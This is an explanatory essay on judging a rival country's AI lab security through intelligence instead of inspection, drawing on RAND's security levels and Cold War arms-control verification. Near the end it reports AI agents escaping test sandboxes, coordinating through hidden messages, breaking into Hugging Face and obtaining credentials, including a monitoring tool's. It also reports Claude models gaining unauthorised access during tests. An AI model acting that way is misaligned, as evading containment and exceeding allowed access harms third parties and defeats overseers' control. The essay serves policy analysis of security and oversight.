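# Judging the security of a rival's AI labs from national intelligence instead of inspection

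## What is being judged, and why use spies instead of inspectors?

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google guard their most capable models, and governments increasingly treat those models as a national security matter. A government may therefore want to know how well a rival country's labs protect their models. It normally has no right to inspect the labs, but it can ask its own intelligence services to judge their security. Washington and Moscow similarly used satellites and signal receivers, called "national technical means", to check compliance with arms control treaties without entering each other's territory. The state judging the labs is the verifier, and the state where the labs operate is the host state.

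### What a thief would take

A trained AI model is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model does its job well, and anyone who copies them has the model. The American research organisation RAND explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why they are worth stealing. The weights combine the results of the data, research and computing that went into the model in one digital object. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while producing a thousand tokens (word fragments) with a finished model costs less than half a cent. A thief avoids nearly all of the expense, as well as the developer's usage rules and monitoring. Nobody can recall a stolen copy either. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its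 time leaked irreversibly.

The damage can spread beyond the victim's country. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) pointed out that leading models had begun to give their owners an edge in cyber operations, and that AI companies held a backlog of thousands of newly found software flaws. Much of the world runs the same software, so a theft in California could expose a hospital in Delhi. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider a system that would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction if its developer failed to secure it. A state that secures its own such system gains little safety if a rival's version leaks, and its caution may cause it to fall behind.

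None of this applies to a model whose developer has published the weights, because nothing remains to steal. That exempts much Chinese work, since Chinese companies, as Lohn noted, have taken the lead in open models. A verifier looking at China therefore has to judge only the security of models that labs have not published.

### Who is trying

A state may put other goals ahead of getting the most advanced model. Lohn told the commission that China's government blocks American AI services, has favoured domestic chips even when this meant shortages, and may fear that foreign developers have planted hidden triggers in their models. Yet Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips, and the three leading American developers have all accused China of distillation, which means training a model to imitate another by using its outputs. Distillation doesn't require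 access to the original model's weights, so even perfect security around them would not stop it.

Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026 that the labs were already prime targets. According to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the companies that build the most advanced models. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said American counterintelligence had fallen far behind, partly because counterterrorism drew resources away after 2001. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the range of targets had widened and now especially included private companies. The witnesses were arguing for more resources. Defense One's account mentions stolen aircraft data and covert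 distillation, but no theft of a leading model's weights.

Court cases offer stronger evidence, but on a smaller scale. David Feith, in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, told the same committee that a jury had convicted Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. Ding had copied more than 2,000 pages of Google's confidential AI material while secretly setting up a company in China. In October, an OpenAI employee was arrested and charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors also allege that the engineer was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets the engineer's wife and son used to leave the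 country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). If the allegations are true, the threat to American labs extends beyond China.

The labs have responded by hiring former intelligence officers. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, cites Reuters counts, based on data from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs, showing that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine in 2025. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, has sat on OpenAI's board since 2024, and David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, is on Anthropic's national security advisory council. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, cites a Financial Times investigation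 which found that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices, and that Anthropic has hired people from the US intelligence community to monitor its own staff. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic warns of applicants with false identities and of states that might pressure employees after they join.

These figures show that the companies take the threat seriously. They are weak evidence of how good the protection is, because a growing company hires more people in every role and it is hard to tell from a job title what attacks someone can stop. A foreign verifier might also conclude that a lab with former intelligence chiefs among its directors and advisers is close to its own government, a conclusion the companies would not welcome.

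Most of this public record concerns American labs as victims. This is not evidence that Chinese labs are safer or less interesting to spies, because American agencies do not announce their operations. RAND cites a Washington Post report that these agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

### Three questions in one

"Is the lab secure?" can mean at least three things, and a verifier that mixes them up will misread its own evidence.

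A lab's security can mean the strength of its defences, or how able an attacker must be to steal from it. It can also mean freedom from compromise, which depends on whether an outsider or a disloyal insider has access to the lab's secrets, detected or not. A badly defended lab may be uncompromised because nobody competent has tried to steal from it, while a well-defended one may employ a spy. A third meaning concerns government access, or whether the host state can take the lab's models for itself or pass them to someone else. This needs no break-in, since an order to the company's management might be enough. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief, but it concedes that labs would find it significantly harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of such operations on their own soil.

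An inspector would be most useful for judging how strong a lab's defences are. With a pass and some expertise, an inspector could see where the weights are stored, count the people who can reach them, read the access rules and watch a hired team try to break in. Even then, people could dispute the result, since RAND says that deciding which real systems meet which standard is challenging and even controversial.

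The inspector would do worse at detecting whether a lab has been compromised. The lab's own security staff have already searched the logs and machines an inspector would see, and a good intruder has hidden from them. According to RAND, most intrusions by "advanced persistent threats", the skilled and patient groups that often work for states, last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by highly resourced states never became public. A clean inspection should therefore reassure a verifier only a little. An intelligence service, unlike an inspector, may notice the stolen material in the thief's possession.

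Inspectors can see almost nothing of the host government's access to a lab. That access depends on the country's laws, on orders that may be secret, and on what officials would do in a crisis. Inspectors can ask about these things, but the people answering live under that government and may not be free to tell the truth.

### RAND's scale of attackers

Calling a lab secure means little without saying which attacker its defences must withstand. Much later work uses the vocabulary of RAND's 2024 report. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from password guessing to bribery and armed break-in. With the experts' help, they estimated how feasible each would be for five grades of attacker. Each grade has a matching security level (SL).

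| Level | What the system can likely thwart | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; indiscriminate mass attacks |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunistic efforts | Lone professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates or insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations they can mount more than 100 times a year |
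| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | Leading states, in rare and costly operations tailored to one target |

The same intelligence agency can be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5. The levels differ in how much the agency wants the target and how much it will spend to get it. So a verifier that places a rival's lab on this scale still has to judge how badly some third state wants what the lab holds.

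RAND listed protective measures for each security level, and each list includes the measures from the levels below it. SL2 requires keeping the weights on servers and off personal machines. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats and routine sweeps for hidden devices. SL4 adds isolation of the stored weights and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. RAND described these lists as estimated minimum requirements, not a complete standard. The absence of several SL4 measures would be good evidence that a lab could not hold off an intelligence agency, but having them all would not prove that it could.

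The scale is also least reliable for strong attackers, where rival states would most need it. The experts agreed far more closely about what weak attackers can do than about what strong ones can, and they disagreed widely about physical intrusion, tampering with suppliers and recruiting insiders. So two competent analysts with the same facts could disagree in good faith about whether a lab meets SL4.

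RAND lightly revised the report in June 2024, correcting its formatting and adding to an appendix. Later work has extended it in two directions. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the five-step scale to know-how as well as weights, meaning the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. It lists 44 ways to steal know-how. Unlike weights, know-how has no single location, and a thief can learn some of it from a short conversation or a look at a screen. Ding's 2,000 pages contained know-how of this kind, and a microphone in an office could collect more.

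Other work concentrates on SL5, the top of the scale. Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, promises a draft technical standard and a roadmap. A first revision of an SL5 standard already exists. It covers things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and hardware, so that SL5 remains achievable by 2028 or 2029. If that timetable is realistic, a verifier should be skeptical that any lab, including those in its own country, can already withstand a leading state's full effort.

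### Why not just send someone to look?

The host state has reason to refuse inspection. An inspector who is competent to judge a lab's defences must learn where they are weak, which would help a thief. The inspector might also leave with valuable know-how without copying a single file. Baker and colleagues therefore limit their study to ways of checking AI agreements that could protect models, data and code from theft.

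The verifier has its own reasons to distrust a guided visit, since the host picks the day, the rooms and the staff who answer questions. RAND distinguishes five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the lab's internal use, public services, and installations on a customer's premises. It also lists less secure extra copies of the weights as one way around a lab's main defences. Even if inspectors toured a well-secured data centre, a forgotten copy could remain on a research machine elsewhere.

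Intelligence services can collect information without a rival's permission. Imagery intelligence uses pictures, mostly from satellites and aircraft. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. Human intelligence comes from people with inside knowledge, whether a service recruited them or they volunteered. Cyber intelligence comes from computers and networks that a service has secretly accessed. Open-source intelligence uses material anyone may lawfully obtain, such as job advertisements, court records and company filings. The hiring counts above are an example.

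Baker and colleagues include national intelligence among six possible layers of verification for AI agreements. They name human, cyber and signals collection, and treat satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements. They note that states have done this before and may be able to do it alone. They also warn that it is more adversarial than the alternatives and harder for third parties to check, and that nobody knows how well it would work.

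## How did arms control come to rely on national intelligence?

States used spies to check arms agreements long before they had satellites. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without giving anyone a right to inspect. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so agents and newspapers could report on it well before it went to sea. Britain's Admiralty accepted that it might miss a small excess in tonnage but expected to notice a large one. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) contrasts these treaties with the failure to limit armies and air forces in the same years. A factory making civilian aircraft could soon switch to bombers, and outsiders could not easily tell which it was preparing to build.

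### From inspectors to satellites

After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union both thought that serious arms limits would require inspectors, and both feared what inspectors would see. A 1951 CIA report observed that thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but would put more American secrets at risk. By early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspectors.

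In 1964 a proposal to freeze missile numbers failed for a similar reason. The Americans asked to inspect both missile bases and space-launch sites, and the Soviets refused. But on 26 May 1972 the two governments signed two agreements that did not rely on inspectors. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted each country's missile defences to two areas, with at most 100 launchers in each. An interim agreement, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced it, capped the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines.

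Coe and Vaynman attribute the change over those eight years to satellites, which had become good enough for each side to monitor the other without permission. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, give more weight to changes in the missiles themselves. American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space-launch facilities by 1962, but the space programme and the missile force used the same boosters and launch sites, so a photograph of a pad did not show what the pad was for. By the late 1960s the Soviets were putting long-range missiles in hardened underground silos, while their space rockets grew larger and stayed at well-known sites. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts could easily tell the two apart, and American negotiators stopped demanding inspections.

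Better cameras and more recognisable missiles probably both helped make SALT I possible, but which helped more matters for AI labs. If the cameras mattered more, better intelligence collection might one day make a similar agreement on lab security possible. There is less reason for hope if the main change was that missiles became easy to recognise, because a verifier cannot make a rival's good security look different from bad security.

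### The three-part bargain

Article XII of the ABM Treaty commits each side to using its own "national technical means" to check compliance, in a manner consistent with "generally recognized principles of international law". Each side also promises not to interfere with the other's means when they operate in that way, and not to use deliberate concealment that impedes them. SALT I repeats these commitments.

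Neither agreement defined national technical means. American officials worried that public recognition of satellite photography would disturb Moscow. The State Department (1972) nevertheless told President Nixon, when it submitted the agreements to him, that the second promise would prohibit, for example, interference with an orbiting satellite used to verify the treaty. It added that neither country would have to change how it operated its collection systems. The physicists Garwin and Sagdeev say the ABM Treaty set the precedent of acknowledging such means as acceptable and banning interference with them. Governments had tolerated some of this spying for years, but now they had a legal duty not to interfere with it.

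The ban on concealment did not require changes in "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could keep the roof. The ban was aimed at new concealment, and a joint US-Soviet commission would hear complaints about it.

Seven years later the two governments spelled out these duties in a second agreement on long-range weapons, the SALT II treaty (1979), which the United States never ratified. It prohibited shelters over missile silos if they impeded verification. It also required the two sides to make some aircraft easier to identify by giving them "functionally related observable differences", visible features that showed whether an aircraft could do a particular job such as bombing. The Soviet Union agreed to alter 31 tanker aircraft within six months of the treaty taking effect, so that the United States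 could tell from its sensors that they were not heavy bombers.

### The quarrel over telemetry

Each side could count the other's launchers in photographs, but photographs revealed much less about what a missile could do, so each side also listened to the other's missile tests. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground. Anyone with a suitable receiver can record the telemetry and work out, among other things, how heavy a load of warheads the missile could carry. SALT II used that weight to define a "heavy" missile, so the treaty depended on signals that the tester could scramble.

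The negotiators compromised by letting each side encrypt its telemetry except when doing so impeded verification of the treaty's provisions. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, an American participant called this a "Catch 22" because the Soviets said they would not encrypt any information that the provisions covered, but then would not include in the provisions what the Americans wanted to see. The participant counted this among the concessions that made it impossible to support the treaty in good conscience.

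A more basic problem with the compromise was that only the state that encrypted a signal knew what was in it. A verifier that could not read the signal had trouble showing that the hidden part was data it was entitled to. An AI lab would present the same problem on a much larger scale, because its routine security includes encrypting the information a verifier would most want to read.

### Mostly an arrangement between two countries

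Treaty promises not to interfere with another state's surveillance or conceal activities from it are uncommon. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) compares 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties dating from 1959 to 2015, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. It found ten non-interference clauses and seven bans on concealment, all in bilateral treaties. Satellites and listening posts belong to individual states, and according to the paper, the clauses legalised surveillance between the two parties. It concludes that a multilateral AI treaty protecting these means of surveillance would be novel.

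The multilateral Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not come into force, also contains a non-interference clause, in Article IV(6). The Cold War agreements banned concealment, but Article IV(7) of the test-ban treaty gives each state a right to protect sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to the treaty. Many governments were willing to leave each other's satellites alone but kept more freedom to hide things from them. The parties to an agreement on AI labs would probably want the same freedom, even if only the United States and China signed it.

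### Would a recruited insider or a hacked network count?

A non-interference clause protects only means of verification that operate consistently with "generally recognized principles of international law", and the treaties do not list these principles. That omission caused little difficulty for satellites, which orbit above a country's airspace, but it matters a great deal for a spy inside a lab or a hidden program on its computers.

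Article IV(5) of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows states to use information from national technical means if it is obtained consistently with international law, "including that of respect for the sovereignty of States". The reference to sovereignty was new. According to *Article IV*, the US government's analysis of that part of the treaty, some governments did not want to authorise national technical means at all, because they expected the states with the best systems to use them in a discriminatory way. They failed to prevent this authorisation but obtained the reference to sovereignty. The US government maintained that the reference added nothing, since respect for sovereignty was already part of international law.

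This complaint was about unequal powers of surveillance more than espionage itself. Suspicion of foreign visitors also played a part. Late in the talks, China held firmly to its position on potential abuses of on-site inspection, according to CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*. No one settled whether "national technical means" could include secret agents. The American analysis lists examples such as satellites, ships, aircraft, ground stations and nationally owned sensors like those in the treaty's own network. The list is open-ended, but everything on it can work from outside the other state's territory. The same analysis describes interference as destroying, blinding or jamming, which are actions taken against sensors.

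General international law doesn't settle whether states may spy on one another in peacetime. Beim (2018), in *Enforcing a Prohibition on International Espionage*, finds the law clear about spying in wartime but "strangely silent" about spying in peacetime. Lubin argues that states have a recognised prerogative to spy on one another in peacetime, subject to limits. But secretly entering another country to collect information may conflict with its territorial integrity, and almost certainly breaks its criminal law. Governments condemn foreign spies and employ their own, so their conduct can support either view. The law on hacking is no clearer. *Shades of Grey*, a study of cyber intelligence, describes little progress towards agreed international limits. The restraints it covers are mostly national, and many followed public anger over leaks.

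A recruited insider almost certainly falls outside national technical means. The word "technical" suggests this, since *The Legality of International Espionage* treats human sources as the oldest form of collection, in use before any technological means existed. The test-ban treaty supports the same reading. Article IV(37) lets a state base an inspection request on "any relevant technical information" from its national means, and an engineer's account of a careless colleague hardly fits that description.

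Network intrusion has a better claim than human agents to count as "technical means", because Beim's definition of espionage classes hacking as technical. But it affects machines inside the host state, which would call it a violation of sovereignty, and the American analysis does not mention it. A practical problem is that if penetrating a lab counted as technical means, the non-interference clause would forbid the lab to delete the verifier's software or dismiss its agent, and it is hard to imagine a government knowingly agreeing to that.

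A verifier can still use what its spies report. The clauses protect only certain methods of collection and leave the legal status of the others as unclear as it was before. If a verifier relies on an agent or on access to a hacked network, the host state can arrest the agent or close the hole in the network without breaking the treaty.

### The price of letting inspectors in

If the clauses protect so little, it may seem odd that states did not insist on inspectors as well. Coe and Vaynman explain this with a model of two states. One can arm in secret, and the other can monitor it, offer it a better settlement in return for restraint, or respond with force or weapons of its own. They first ask when an agreement could work with outside monitoring alone. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is:

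δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. Secret arming costs k and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. Success brings the cheating state G more than it would get if caught and punished. The left-hand side is the expected penalty for cheating. S is the value that the agreement creates by avoiding an arms race or war, τ is the probability that outside monitoring detects cheating that has not yet succeeded, and δ reflects how much the states care about the future. The expression in square brackets is the total chance that the cheating is discovered. If λ is 0.1, better satellites that raised τ from 0.2 to 0.8 would raise this total from 0.28 to 0.82, nearly tripling the expected penalty without any inspections inside the other country.

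When national intelligence can't show well enough whether a rival is complying, inspectors can help, but they may also learn things that would help their government in a war. An agreement must reveal enough to reassure the monitoring state without making the inspected state easy to attack. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. In the 1930s Britain resisted inspection partly because it would have exposed how little war material the country had, which a minister described as the "bareness of the cupboard".

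In the 1990s, the office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors investigating the concealment would also learn about his security. Iraq had reason to fear this, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while Washington was trying to overthrow Saddam. When Iraq obstructed inspectors, American officials took it as a sign that the country was still hiding weapons. A government that keeps foreigners out of its AI labs could likewise be hiding something or just protecting the labs.

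Inspections became possible when the two sides could limit what they revealed. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of missiles whose mobile launchers could move at night and escape satellites. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. The final treaty allowed narrower access, including a sensor at a factory gate that could identify a banned missile without recording the design of a permitted one. American inspectors lived beside the Soviet plant at Votkinsk for 13 years, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount.

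The model assumes that successful cheating becomes public at once, because a newly armed state will show its weapons to gain leverage. But a host state that neglects a lab's defences, or keeps a secret route into its models, gains nothing by announcing it, so the first λ in the brackets contributes almost nothing and the verifier depends on τ. However, the temptation to cheat may be smaller, because most governments want to keep foreign thieves out of their own labs whatever they have promised, and weak monitoring can deter a weak temptation. This reasoning doesn't apply to the host government's own access, which it may want very much.

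The model also assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm, but intelligence about a lab can. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that agreements become harder to sustain as false alarms become more likely, since a state that complies may be punished anyway.

### A missile silo and an AI lab

Some technologies are much easier to monitor from outside than others. Vaynman and Volpe identify two properties that matter. The first is whether an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses. If the two look alike, the verifier needs to get closer. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. An inspector who examines a widely used technology will also learn much about other things.

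Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies and studied 29 episodes, because some technologies changed category over time. Long-range missiles did well on both properties from the 1970s onwards. Five technologies, including cyber weapons and drones, did badly on both in recent decades, which put them in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". The only arms control agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Anti-satellite weapons ended up in the zone because, by the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Moscow repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The superpowers held three rounds of talks, the last of which ended in 1989, but failed to reach an agreement.

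Lab security requires a small change to the first property, because the verifier has to distinguish a secure lab from an insecure one. A silo shows why this is hard:

| | Missile silo | AI lab's defences |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier needs to know | How many there are and where | Which attackers the lab could stop |
| What is visible from outside | The structure and its construction | Buildings, power supply, fences and guards |
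| How quickly it can change | Slowly, with visible building work | Sometimes in minutes, through a password or an access rule |
| What a close look would reveal | Mainly facts about the missile force | Weights, research methods, customers' data and government work |

A satellite image of a silo gives a verifier most of what they need to know, but an image of a data centre does not, because a centre with excellent controls over its model weights may look identical to one where any engineer can copy them. The defences also have to be good everywhere at once, since one forgotten copy of the weights can defeat the protection an expensive building provides, whereas an overlooked silo only makes the count wrong by one.

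In 1967, a senior American official described a similar problem with civilian nuclear plants. The official argued that intelligence could often find the plants, but that it was usually impossible to determine what went on inside them without inspection. Governments eventually admitted international inspectors, and Vaynman and Volpe think they could do so because nuclear technology was isolated from most other military and commercial activity. AI labs lack that isolation because their models may serve both hospitals and intelligence agencies, perhaps on the same machines.

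So lab security looks like a dead-zone case, at least when the verifier wants to know about more than the buildings. Vaynman and Volpe are equally pessimistic about controls on military AI, though their argument concerns what the systems are for, not how secure they are. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities and watch for the effects. For a lab, this might mean watching for stolen models to turn up elsewhere. They concede that a state can then respond only after the damage is done.

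Daley is somewhat more hopeful about monitoring large training runs, which need thousands of chips along with power and cooling. But he warns that an outside observer might infer a lab's development schedule by combining its power use with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific publications. As analysis improves, a host state may come to see even distant observation as a threat and agree to less of it.

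### A duty to keep spies out

Limiting missiles and securing an AI lab differ in a more basic way. A government could let satellites photograph its silos and still keep its promise to limit missiles. A promise to secure an AI lab is a promise to stop outsiders, including the verifier's spies, from learning what is inside. RAND's measures against theft include searching for hidden microphones and watching for disloyal employees. Each of these protects the model weights but also shuts off a source of intelligence. The lab cannot make an exception for the verifier because it has no reliable way to tell a verifier's agent from a thief's, and the same state may employ both.

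The wording of the old treaties does not resolve this conflict. SALT II's general definition of concealment covers only measures that a state takes deliberately to hinder verification. Under that test, a lab could encrypt everything because its purpose is to stop thieves. But almost any concealment at a lab could be justified the same way, so the ban would forbid very little. The telemetry rule also depends on effects, since encryption became a violation when it impeded verification. If negotiators applied that rule to labs, good security would itself be a violation.

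The existing exceptions are little help. The SALT agreements protected current practices, but many labs need defences that they don't yet have. The test-ban treaty lets states protect sensitive installations "not related to this Treaty", but a similar exception in a treaty about lab security wouldn't cover the labs' defences, because they would be the subject of the treaty.

A narrower promise could survive if it did not extend inside the lab. The host state would agree not to blind or jam satellites and other sensors operating from outside its territory, disguise the location or outward appearance of listed facilities, or build decoys. In return, the treaty would explicitly allow the lab to encrypt its data, vet its staff and remove any intruder, whoever sent them. This would keep the 1972 bargain's protection of sensors but limit the ban on concealment to things visible from outside, much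 as SALT II dealt specifically with shelters over silos.

Negotiators could also borrow SALT II's use of visible differences, which had to show that an aircraft such as a tanker could not do a bomber's job. A host state might agree to keep its most sensitive models in separate buildings with their own power supply, which a satellite could confirm. The comparison is imperfect, because a separate building makes some thefts harder but does not show that an employee cannot walk out with the weights.

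Rivals sometimes accept agreements with little monitoring. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that states which previously relied on informal understandings may use such agreements as a hedge when domestic politics becomes uncertain. Under this kind of agreement, the verifier would learn where the main facilities are and whether certain physical protections exist. To learn who can copy the model weights, whether someone already has, or what the host government can demand, the verifier would still have to rely on methods that the lab is entitled to defeat.

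## What can intelligence show about a lab's security?

A verifier that cannot send inspectors still has at least eight sources of evidence about a rival's lab, ranging from public ones that are nearly free to ones that could get an agent imprisoned. Baker and colleagues think intelligence agencies could gather evidence on every part of an AI agreement. Only some of the sources have public cases that can be used to check this claim, so most of the table below relies on reasoning about what each source can reveal.

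| Source | What it informs best | What it misses | How the lab could mislead | What revealing it would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Physical defences | Access rules, stray copies of the weights, intruders | Conspicuous guards around an unimportant building | Little, if commercial images show the same |
| Job adverts, purchases, published policies and laws | Planned defences; the government's formal powers | Whether staff follow the policy; secret orders | Advertising posts it never fills | Almost nothing, though the lab may publish less |
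| Systems visible on the internet | Basic competence | Everything behind the outer layer | A decoy server | The lab fixes the flaw |
| Incidents the lab discloses | Defences, especially speed of detection | Incidents it missed or kept quiet | Choosing which incidents to report | Nothing |
| Intercepted communications | Any of the three questions, if people discuss it | Encrypted or face-to-face conversations | Staged conversations | Staff change how they communicate |
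| Insiders and defectors | Defences; sometimes government orders | What the person never saw, and later changes | A double agent | The person's liberty or life |
| Access to the lab's network | Defences in detail | Offline systems, well-hidden intruders, spoken orders | False files, once it notices | The access itself, and probably a diplomatic row |
| Watching likely thieves | Compromise | Thieves nobody is watching; how the theft happened | Planted documents | A source inside another state's spy service |

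### Buildings, policies and laws

Satellite images show where a data centre is and how its perimeter is guarded, but not what runs inside. In June 2025 the private intelligence company Strider and an American think tank found that China's first underwater AI computing centre, at Hainan, was supporting assistants based on DeepSeek's models (The Washington Times, 2025). Photographs of the coast could not have shown whose models the centre was running. But even this finding only helps a verifier choose which site to study.

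A verifier can learn what a lab is trying to do from its job adverts and purchases, though these are often ambiguous. A lab that advertises for someone to build an insider-threat programme clearly cares about the problem, but it may have had no such programme until then. Specialised purchases would be more useful. If a lab bought hardware that limits how fast data can leave its stores of weights, one of the measures RAND lists for SL4, it would be hard to think of a reason for the order other than protecting the weights.

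Published policies have the same ambiguity. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide push that began in April, after its security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. These are the right kinds of measures, but a foreign analyst would also learn that before the spring, more accounts could reach the weights than Anthropic thought wise. The company didn't publish how many still can, so it's hard for an outsider to place the lab on RAND's scale.

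Public sources are more useful on government access, because laws and official orders are often published. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to suspend access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own employees. Anthropic responded by shutting down all access, according to American Banker's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*. A Chinese analyst could conclude that Washington can legally shut off a lab's models and that the lab will obey. The order is not evidence of whether Washington can also take a copy of the weights. For China, the AI Frontiers guest commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that leading companies must assist their government at any time. An analyst can infer from this what Beijing could demand, but would need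 other evidence to establish what it has taken.

### The DeepSeek database

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's systems from the public internet. Within minutes they found a database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal services, and a visitor could have taken full control of it. The researchers listed what the database contained, went no further on ethical grounds, and told DeepSeek, which promptly secured it.

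This was a failure at the lowest level of RAND's scale, where a lab only has to stop amateurs. It is good evidence that nobody at DeepSeek was checking the company's outer defences carefully that month. It also bears on whether the company was compromised. One team found the hole in minutes and it was open to everyone else, so a verifier should assume that others may have found it too.

DeepSeek's unsecured log database is much weaker evidence about the security of its model weights. Wiz did not report finding any weights there, and DeepSeek was publishing those of its leading models anyway. Some of the carelessness probably extends to unreleased models, since the same managers set the priorities. But a lab may neglect its customer logs and still guard its research closely, and the finding was out of date as soon as DeepSeek fixed the hole.

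Looking from outside also works better for finding poorly secured labs than well-secured ones. A well-run lab would keep its weights on machines that the public internet can't reach, so a lab that met SL2 and one that met SL4 would both look clean to an outside analyst. A lab that expected foreign scans could also set up a decoy server with convincing but worthless contents.

### Do honest labs look worse?

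The most detailed public evidence about any lab's defences in 2026 came from the labs themselves. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped the isolated environments where the company was testing their hacking skills. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline that would be useful to any foreign intelligence service.

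The agents began leaving each other messages in a shared software store on 12 May. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the security team cleaned up the software store after an outage, but the people in charge didn't know about the messages. The alert that led OpenAI to the full story came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message. By then the agents had administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including the monitoring tool's credentials.

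For a verifier, the delay matters more than the break-in. OpenAI had the warnings, but they were spread among different people and nobody put them together. A human spy might benefit from the same problem, though the comparison is imperfect. The agents started on OpenAI's own machines, so their success is better evidence of a disloyal employee's chances than of a foreign hacker's. They also caused an outage, which a careful spy would avoid. OpenAI has since promised tighter control over access to its weights, so the evidence is already becoming outdated.

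Independent review filled little of the gap. Two people from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the models' behaviour, but the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure was outside their remit (METR, 2026). The break-in matters most to a verifier, and what is known about it comes largely from OpenAI.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported incidents of its own, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic maintains that its internal security played no part, because an outside partner had left internet access open by mistake. That may well be right, but an outsider can't check it. In the same post, Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence around these tests. A later report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and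 internal use* (2026), withholds the names of affected organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is sensible, but it means that even a candid lab leaves relevant details out of what it publishes.

A foreign analyst should not rank labs' security by counting published incidents, because the count depends on what each lab discloses. This method would place OpenAI and Anthropic below a lab that had published nothing. Suppose two labs each suffer ten serious incidents in a year, and one reports eight of them while the other reports none. The difference in their counts reflects their honesty, not their defences. The silent lab may even have the weaker defences, because a lab can only report incidents it notices, and the silent lab may have noticed fewer.

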